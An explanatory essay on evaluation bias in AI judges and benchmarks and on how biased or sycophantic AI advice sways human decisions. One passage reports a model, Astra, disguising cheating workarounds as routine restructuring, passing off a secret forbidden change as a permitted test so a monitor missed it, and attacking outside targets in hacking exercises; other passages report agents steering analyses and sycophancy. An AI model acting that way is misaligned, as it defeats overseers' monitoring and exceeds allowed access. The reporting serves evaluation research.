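A tester who used only one order could report that A is much better than B, or that it is worse, depending on the order. At most 70 of the 100 verdicts carry information about quality, because the other 30 changed when the order was reversed. Verdicts can also change because the judge is guessing. A guess has an even chance of coming out the same way twice, so if guessing caused all 30 changes, the judge probably guessed on about 60 questions, and about 30 of the 70 stable verdicts would be luck. A tester can easily tell order bias from guessing, because order bias makes the changed verdicts favour one position, while guessing makes them favour both about equally.

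Order bias doesn't always make a result look more dramatic. To check whether its simulated coding tasks were realistic, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. With Astra in the simulation, it picked the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Suppose that 30 percent of those verdicts depended only on position and that the order was random. Half of these would pick the simulated record by chance. If $q$ is the share among the remaining verdicts, then

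$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7\,q = 0.426$$

and $q$ is 39.4 percent. OpenAI's account of this test gives no figure for order effects, so the 30 percent is only an illustration, but any such bias would make the simulation look more realistic than it is.

A model's bias toward its own text is harder to establish because that text may be better, so the tester needs other judges for comparison. If a model prefers its own answers in 65 percent of pairs and unrelated judges prefer them in 55 percent, the bias is about 10 percentage points, not the 15 measured from an even split. In Queen and Zou's retest of 50 findings, this preference was one of the few effects that had grown stronger, so CoBBLEr's age is no reason to dismiss the problem.

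The grading experiment described earlier suggests that previous scores may also influence judges. If a safety team shows a second judge the first judge's rating, the second rating may be less independent than the team thinks.

Length can even change which model comes out ahead. OpenAI reports that HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, can reward longer answers because they have more opportunities to meet the scoring criteria. It therefore adjusts each score:

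$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - 2.99 \times \frac{\text{length} - 2000}{500}$$

where length is the average number of characters in an answer.

| Model | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The oldest model scores highest before adjusting for answer length, and the newest scores highest after. The adjustment is sensible, but it also penalizes answers that are longer because they contain something useful, so neither ranking can be taken as the true one.

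Finally, a model can influence its judge by how it describes its actions. In coding tasks that Astra could complete only by cheating, it often described its workarounds as ordinary restructuring of the code, which was part of why the monitor missed some of them. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a system in secret. Astra presented one forbidden change as a permitted test, and a monitor that could see all its reasoning and actions did not find the change suspicious enough to flag. These are not framing effects in the strict sense, because the descriptions were misleading. But a model that words its reports well can easily mislead a judge that relies on that wording.

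### Swapping, several judges and human checks

Swapping the order of the answers and combining the two verdicts removes the advantage of a position, but doubles the number of judgments. It doesn't correct for the effects of length, a preference for the judge's own text or misleading descriptions, because these stay with the answer when it moves. An earlier score is easier to deal with, since the tester can hide it.

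Several judges help when their errors are independent. If three judges are each wrong about 20 percent of pairs, a majority of them is wrong only when at least two err together:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to about 10 percent. If all three make the same mistakes, it stays at 20 percent. Real judges are probably somewhere in between, given how often the 71 models compared earlier made the same mistakes. Using judges from different developers can dilute a preference for one model's own text, but it won't correct a bias toward long or confident answers if all the judges share it.

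People can catch errors that all the model judges share, but only in the cases they read, which is a serious limitation when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI's monitor gave 34 of Astra's 54,218 results one of its two highest severity ratings. Reviewers who read those 34 would find any false alarms, but not the cases the monitor missed. If it missed another 34, a reviewer sampling the remaining results at random would have to read about 1,600 of them, on average, to find one.

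People also have biases. Human checks are probably least reliable for sycophancy, which OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update failed to detect.

### One case, dozens of questions

A test whose questions are each worded in only one way can mislead even if the judge scores every answer correctly. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the wording matters in law, medicine, finance and robotics. It turns 756 cases with known answers into 54,756 questions. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a chain store whose local branch has closed. Some questions name the right answer ("Is this a courts question?") and others a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). Some are negated ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), and some add a premise that points to one of the options.

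The researchers tested nine open models on the first three subjects, requiring them to answer without a chain of thought. The table shows the multiple-choice results. The middle columns give accuracy when the question names an option without giving a premise, and the last column gives the share of cases where the model answered every version correctly.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right option named | Wrong option named | Every version correct |
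|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4% | 89.5% | 29.3% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.5% | 84.5% | 41.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 81.6% | 47.7% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 84.4% | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.8% | 67.3% | 61.0% | 31.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 87.9% | 27.5% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 60.3% | 73.7% | 54.5% | 30.4% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 54.2% | 79.7% | 44.0% | 13.0% |
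| Phi-4 14B | 59.7% | 70.3% | 55.0% | 35.2% |

Small models tend to accept whatever option the question names. The gap between the middle columns is 60 points for Gemma 3 4B and 6 for Llama 3.1 70B, and it shrinks as models get larger in every family. Gemma 3 4B would rank first of the nine models if a tester happened to name the right option, and nearly last if the tester named a wrong one.

The results look even worse for yes–no questions. Average accuracy was between 52 and 61 percent, and no model correctly answered every version of even one case. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail because of how a question is phrased rather than because they lack knowledge.

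The yes–no result supports that conclusion only weakly. A model that always says "yes" would get about half of these questions right, so an average of 52 to 61 percent is little evidence of knowledge that could be applied inconsistently. Each case also has about 63 yes–no versions. Even a model that got 99 percent of them right, with errors spread at random, would answer every version correctly in only $0.99^{63}$, or 53 percent, of the cases. Some of the questions are also confusing. One template has the form "Given this premise, is this not A?", and the benchmark counts "no" as correct when A is the right answer, though many English speakers would say "yes" to mean that it is A.

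The multiple-choice result is stronger evidence. Phi-4's average accuracy was 59.7 percent, so even with complete consistency it could have answered every version correctly in at most 59.7 percent of cases. It did so in 35.2 percent, which makes its inconsistency substantial but far from total.

Misleading premises may have seemed to do little harm only because of how the questions were written. Accuracy was between 67 and 85 percent when a premise pointed to a wrong option, higher than the 55 to 62 percent for neutral questions without a premise. A misleading premise shouldn't make a question easier. The published templates for the questions with misleading premises still name the correct option, which probably explains the high scores.

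In the robotics test, GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot. It completed 56 percent of a task on average with neutral instructions, 55 percent with supportive ones and 52 percent with misleading ones. It succeeded under all the slanted instructions in only 3.7 percent of cases. Some of this variation may be chance, and repeated runs of identical instructions would show how much. Some misleading instructions also contradicted themselves, for example by calling it inappropriate to put objects on a table and then asking the robot to put them there.

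These results come from models of at most 70 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4.1 mini, so they don't show how consistent the strongest models are. Models with similar averages can still behave very differently. The averages for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B are less than half a point apart, but Llama answered every version correctly in more than twice as many cases.

### How many wordings does a safety test need?

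Safety results can also change a great deal with the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model should respond to a clearer rule, so the drop isn't a bias. But a tester could reasonably have written either version, and would have reported a rate of 12 percent with one and 0.4 percent with the other.

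A safety result from one wording is therefore evidence about that wording, however often the tester repeats it. The uncertainty in an average rate $p$ over all reasonable wordings is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{w} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $w$ is the number of wordings, $N$ the total number of runs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true rate between wordings. Suppose the average rate is 12 percent and $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points. With 500 runs of one wording, the standard error is 5.2 points. With 50 runs of each of ten wordings, it is 2.1 points, for the same number of runs.

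Finding the average result across several wordings needn't take more computing power than testing one. Finding the worst wording does take more, because 50 runs will often miss a failure that happens once in a hundred. For safety, the worst wording may matter most, since users and attackers can try as many as they like. Tests of hidden malicious instructions already account for this. On one set of attacks by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

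People also have to check that each new wording still means the same thing. For *Framing QA*, a language model drafted the variants and specialists in each field accepted or rejected them, but some doubtful ones remained.

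## Do biased models bias the people they advise?

People often follow a model's advice even when the model favours an option for no good reason. Professional analysts in an Anthropic experiment chose their AI agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time, even though researchers had picked that option at random and told the agent to favour it. But advice also contains information, and in a much broader experiment, talking to a sycophantic model moved people away from their initial leanings on average.

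A bias takes two steps to reach a decision. Something in the prompt shifts the model's advice, and the advice then shifts what the person does. For numerical estimates,

$$\text{shift in the decision} = w \times \text{shift in the advice}$$

where $w$ is how far the person moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance. If an irrelevant number raises a model's estimate of a cost by $100, and a client moves 30 percent of the way towards whatever the model says, the client's estimate ends up $30 higher than it would have been. Most experiments measure only one of the two steps.

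### From the prompt to the advice

A November 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether drug advertisements affect which drug a model chooses, using 12 models and 33 scenarios. Models chose the advertised drug 35.0 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it. They disclosed the advertisement only 29.9 percent of the time. Models' explanations often omit other cues that influenced their answers, too.

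The study found no clear shift towards a suboptimal drug, which suggests that the advertisements mostly moved choices between about equally suitable drugs. That is reassuring for patients' health but less so for whoever pays for the drugs. An advertisement also pushes every user in the same direction. If doctors followed the model half the time, a shift of 12.6 percentage points in the advice would still change about 6 in 100 prescriptions.

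Models also advise people by analysing data for them. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out longer tasks, can now run a whole statistical study. As with a test for anchoring, researchers can run a study in many defensible ways, which may support different conclusions.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents the same data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs about the answer. The agents reported different and often opposing conclusions in all four fields tested (political science, public health, psychology and biology). After trying several analyses, they tended to select a final one that matched their assigned belief. A user who only mentions what they expect to find may have less effect, because assigning a belief is a much stronger push.

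This influence can be hard to detect. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) put the same prior belief in the prompts of two agents, Codex and Claude Code, and the belief changed different parts of their work. Whether the prompt appeared to have biased the analysis depended on whether one compared the estimated effects or the written conclusions. A client who checks only one of these could miss the problem.

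Precise instructions seem to help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) had agents analyse medical data in which the exposure was called a vaccine, alcohol or just "X". The data also recorded follow-up visits and medication use, which came after the exposure. Suppose an exposure raises the rate of a disease by 5 percentage points, and 3 of those points come from medication that exposed people take. An analysis that compares only people with the same medication use will miss those 3 points and find an effect of only 2.

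The model GLM-5.2 got different results for the vaccine than for the other two exposures. The gap narrowed when the prompt stated that the goal was to measure the total effect, and when it also explained that visits and medication use came after the exposure. An analyst who knows that vaccines are usually safe can reasonably be surprised by a result that suggests harm and ask for more evidence. But the name of the exposure can't change which measurements came after it, so it shouldn't affect whether the analysis adjusts for them.

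### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, of Anthropic, studied how AI advice affects decisions in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026). They recruited analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand a programme that gives farms advice. Fifty of them worked with the coding agent Claude Code.

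Each analyst had to make four choices between two reasonable methods. One was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. The other three were about the method of comparison, which farms to include and how to weight the data. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, without telling the analyst. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence contradicted it.

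Since a coin decided which side the agent took, analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time. They agreed in 86 percent of cases. Obozrevatel's report on the study gives the rates for the separate choices, which ranged from 81 percent for which farms to include to 92 percent for the measure of productivity. If a share $s$ of the choices simply followed the agent and the rest were independent of it, then

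$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2} = 0.86$$

and $s$ is 0.72. On this reading, the coin toss determined nearly three quarters of the choices.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a view before seeing the agent's argument changed their minds 60 percent of the time when the argument contradicted that view and 6 percent of the time when it supported it. The 6 percent figure is a control for how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

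As in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, both options were reasonable, so no individual choice was a mistake. Unlike the wheel, though, the agent gave the analysts arguments. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* makes the fair point that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's own judgement. But the agent would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed differently, and the analysts apparently heard a case for only one side.

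When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent explicitly credited the agent. Models similarly omit cues from their explanations, and the omission is ambiguous in the same way. An analyst who repeats a good argument may have checked it and come to believe it, in which case it was one of their actual reasons for the choice.

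The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agents favoured expansion, 54 percent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 percent when the agents leaned against it. With roughly 25 analysts in each group, this 18-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points. TecnoAndroid reports one-sided p-values of 0.037 for the simplest analysis and 0.069 for the main one, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics. By that stage, the analysts could compare their numerical results with a fixed threshold for success, which left less room for persuasion. The agents' earlier advice may still have affected those results.

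The 86 percent figure probably overstates an ordinary agent's influence, because the researchers told these agents to take a side and argue for it. An agent with a mild preference might just mention both options. But the participants knew the subject and had data to check, and people without that knowledge may be easier to sway. The study also covered only one task.

The experiment also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better without an agent. Only 3 of the 50 who used one made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked alone. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. But the 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average, so the agents may have had little to do with these differences.

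### How much weight should advice get?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own correct judgement. To measure it, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the output, and whether the output was right. A common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a program suggests 60 percent and the pathologist settles on 50 percent, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5.

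In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a program's predictions. In each round, they made half of their estimates under time pressure. The program analysed images and wasn't described as a language model, but its users face the same question of how much to trust it.

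The experts performed better overall with the program, but in about 7 percent of cases they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after faulty advice. Rosbach and colleagues count these cases as automation bias and cite earlier medical studies with rates between 6 and 11 percent. Some of the 7 percent may not be due to the program, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how many correct estimates become wrong anyway. It would also have shown whether practice contributed to the improvement, since the experts always worked alone first.

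Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The experts relied more on the program when they were rushed. Those with more experience relied on it less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

The program's prediction had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first estimate, and Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. That label doesn't fit very well, because a prediction from a useful program is evidence, and a random number isn't. If the two sources are unbiased and make independent errors, the weight that gives the most accurate result is

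$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_I$ is the typical size of the person's error and $\sigma_A$ that of the advice. When both are typically off by 10 points, the best weight is 0.5. When the program is typically off by only 5 points, it is 0.8. An expert who gives the advice a weight of 0.5 could therefore be relying on it too little. A better sign of automation bias would be experts giving wrong predictions as much weight as right ones when they had the means to tell them apart.

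People also ignore good advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They often overrode its confident predictions. Many of them would have made fewer errors if they had trusted the tool more. So warning people against automation bias could do harm if they already trust a good tool too little.

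### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Advice can also affect whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The study asked participants six hard questions about film details, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the AI model in the experiments, almost always got wrong.

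In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without an AI and 6 percent when they could ask one for advice. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, people earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

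| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI were also much more confident in their answers. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

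The advice replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, and it must also have led some people to give up a correct answer that they knew or could have guessed. The share of correct answers fell by more than half when no money was at stake, and it would have stayed the same if only the "I don't know" responses had changed.

People were more careful when money was at stake. In Study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when they could win or lose money, compared with 5.44 otherwise, and in all three studies people with AI gave more correct answers when they were paid for accuracy. But the advice still cost them money. In the last row of the table, people with AI got 14 percent of the questions right and 79 percent wrong, which under the payment rule comes to an average loss of 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

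Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing how bad the model was on these questions, and someone whose assistant is usually right could reasonably trust it on a question about a turtle. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. That case may now be the more relevant one, because three newer models they checked, including GPT-5.5, were often right on every question except the hardest.

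The film experiments test the effect of factual errors, not cognitive biases. But they suggest that people who get biased advice may be unlikely to withhold judgement, even when that would be the best option.

### Two results on sycophancy

If people trust advice this readily, sycophantic advice should make them more extreme, because it repeats their own opinion with added arguments. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) report evidence of this from research on 11 models and 2,405 participants. After receiving sycophantic responses about conflicts with other people, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise.

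Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, seem to find the opposite. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists use to study decisions. In one, participants decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and in another they estimate a person's taxes. The experiment went like this:

1. The participant read about the task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount.
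2. The participant then had no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes.
3. The participant made a final decision, for real money in most of the tasks.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. But it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their average decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a conversation, and the gap was 0.22 smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow.

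The two studies can both be right because they make different comparisons. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the preprint by Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that was deliberately the opposite, so it doesn't show what would have happened without any AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment allows both kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings |
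|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot instead of no conversation | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic chatbot instead of no conversation | −0.03 (not significantly different from zero) |
| More sycophantic chatbot instead of the ordinary one | +0.18 |

Like Cheng and colleagues' results, the last row shows that more sycophancy pushes people further towards what they already thought. The first row shows that an ordinary chatbot's useful information can outweigh this push. So a conversation with a mildly sycophantic model can be better than no conversation but still worse than one with a model that isn't sycophantic.

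Across tasks and chatbots, the gap between people with opposite leanings was about 0.011 standard deviations larger for each extra percentage point of arguments on the user's side. If the ordinary chatbot had given 50 percent instead of 62, the gap would have shrunk by another 0.13, for a total of about 0.35. By this rough estimate, sycophancy cancelled more than a third of the reduction that a balanced chatbot would have produced, though the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship outside the range of much of the data.

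The topics differed too. Estimating taxes or dividing $3 involves facts and considerations that a chatbot can point out in a few minutes. When someone describes a quarrel with a friend, the model gets only one side, so it has less to add, and the user has more reason to want approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks in their experiment, but their moral tasks were mostly about money and strangers.

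Their result is also consistent with the finding that people become surer of themselves. Participants who talked to the ordinary chatbot were more certain of their final decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty further but apparently improved accuracy less. Certainty is helpful if the advice has improved the decision. The ordinary chatbot did reduce errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, but users can't judge the quality of advice by how sure it makes them feel.

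The main figure of 0.22 deserves some caution. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two choices, and in such tasks any random change of mind brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty about them, the overall effect fell to 0.13 but remained significant. Moving away from one's initial leaning also isn't always an improvement, particularly in tasks that depend on personal values.

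It is also unclear how the effect develops over months of use. The effect didn't fade over the ten tasks, and people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings more than others did. But nobody in the experiment returned to the same conversation day after day. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite Batista and Griffiths (2026), in which AI use may have strengthened confirmation bias in a classic test of how people look for evidence.

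Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas users in OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update had seemed to like it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as validating as users want. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as a typical model among the 54 others they tested, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

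### Feedback between people and AI

People's biases can enter a model through its training data, and the model can pass them on to other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, with 1,401 participants across several experiments. In one, people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They leaned slightly towards "sad", choosing it about 53 percent of the time. A program trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65 percent of the time. New participants who saw the program's judgements became more likely to answer "sad".

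The program exaggerated the bias because leaning towards the more common answer was an easy way to predict noisy human answers. Let $b$ be the original bias in people's answers, $a$ the factor by which training multiplies it, and $w$ the weight that people give to the program. After one round, their bias is

$$b' = (1 - w)\,b + w\,a\,b = \left[1 + w(a - 1)\right] b$$

Here $b$ is 3 percentage points and the program's bias is 15 points, so $a$ is 5. With a weight of 0.3, which Rosbach and colleagues give as typical for advice between people, people's bias would grow from 3 to 6.6 points. If a second program then learned from their answers and exaggerated their bias by the same factor, the bias would reach about 14.5 points after the next round. A program with no bias has an $a$ of 0 and would reduce people's bias by 30 percent per round. Glickman and Sharot likewise found that an accurate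 program improved people's judgements.

Their program was a small image classifier that learned directly from people's answers. Language models learn from far more varied data and go through post-training, so there's no reason to expect them to multiply every bias by five. The experiments also followed the loop only from people to a program and back to people, not through many generations of models. We don't know how fast such a loop would run with language models.

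The analysts in Anthropic's experiment show one way a model's bias could spread unnoticed. If people publish a model's arguments as their own, developers who train the next model on that text can't easily tell which arguments came from people. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that AI systems could shape policy decisions and research through arbitrary preferences that nobody chose.

### What users can do

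Developers can remove some biases by retraining a model, but the simplest precaution for users is to form a judgement before asking for advice. Anthropic's figures suggest that this gives some protection. Analysts who had already stated a view ended up on the agent's side 60 percent of the time when it disagreed with them and 94 percent when it agreed. A coin flip determined the agent's side, so the two cases should be about equally common, which makes these analysts' overall agreement rate about 77 percent. The rate for all choices was 86 percent, so analysts without a prior view must have agreed even more often. Some of this difference may arise because people who form a view early are more stubborn or better informed, and 60 percent is still a high rate of changing sides.

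Writing the judgement down also lets users see afterwards how much the advice changed their minds. But they shouldn't tell the model what they wrote, at least not at first, because stating an opinion makes a sycophantic answer more likely.

Users can also ask a model for the strongest case for the rival option. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent that defended only one of two reasonable methods could lead an analyst to adopt it without seriously considering the other. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on decisions better than how agreeable or flattering the chatbot was. Asking for arguments against one's plan may therefore help more than asking a model to be less flattering. None of these experiments directly tested whether showing people both options reduces a model's influence.

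Users can also run a simple version of a matched control. Someone deciding whether to accept a job offer can ask in one conversation as a person inclined to accept, and in a separate one as a person inclined to refuse. If the recommendation follows the inclination each time, it contains little independent advice. For data analysis, users can specify what they want to measure and which factors to adjust for before the agent sees the results, so that bias can influence fewer of its choices.

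Hiding advice until people ask for it is unlikely to be enough. In the film experiments, most people requested the advice when it was hidden, so they declined to answer about as rarely as people who saw it automatically. Making people responsible for errors worked somewhat better, but even with money at stake, people with AI advice declined far fewer questions than those without it.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

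Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A general chatbot asked about a quarrel or an investment will mostly fall outside both groups.

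Being aware of a model's influence may also be a weak safeguard by itself. After Anthropic's experiment, 52 percent of the analysts who answered the final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as those who acknowledged the agent's leading role. The Act's requirement that people be able to override a system is of little use to someone who agrees with the system, so an employer who wants real oversight would do better to check how often staff reject advice known to be wrong.
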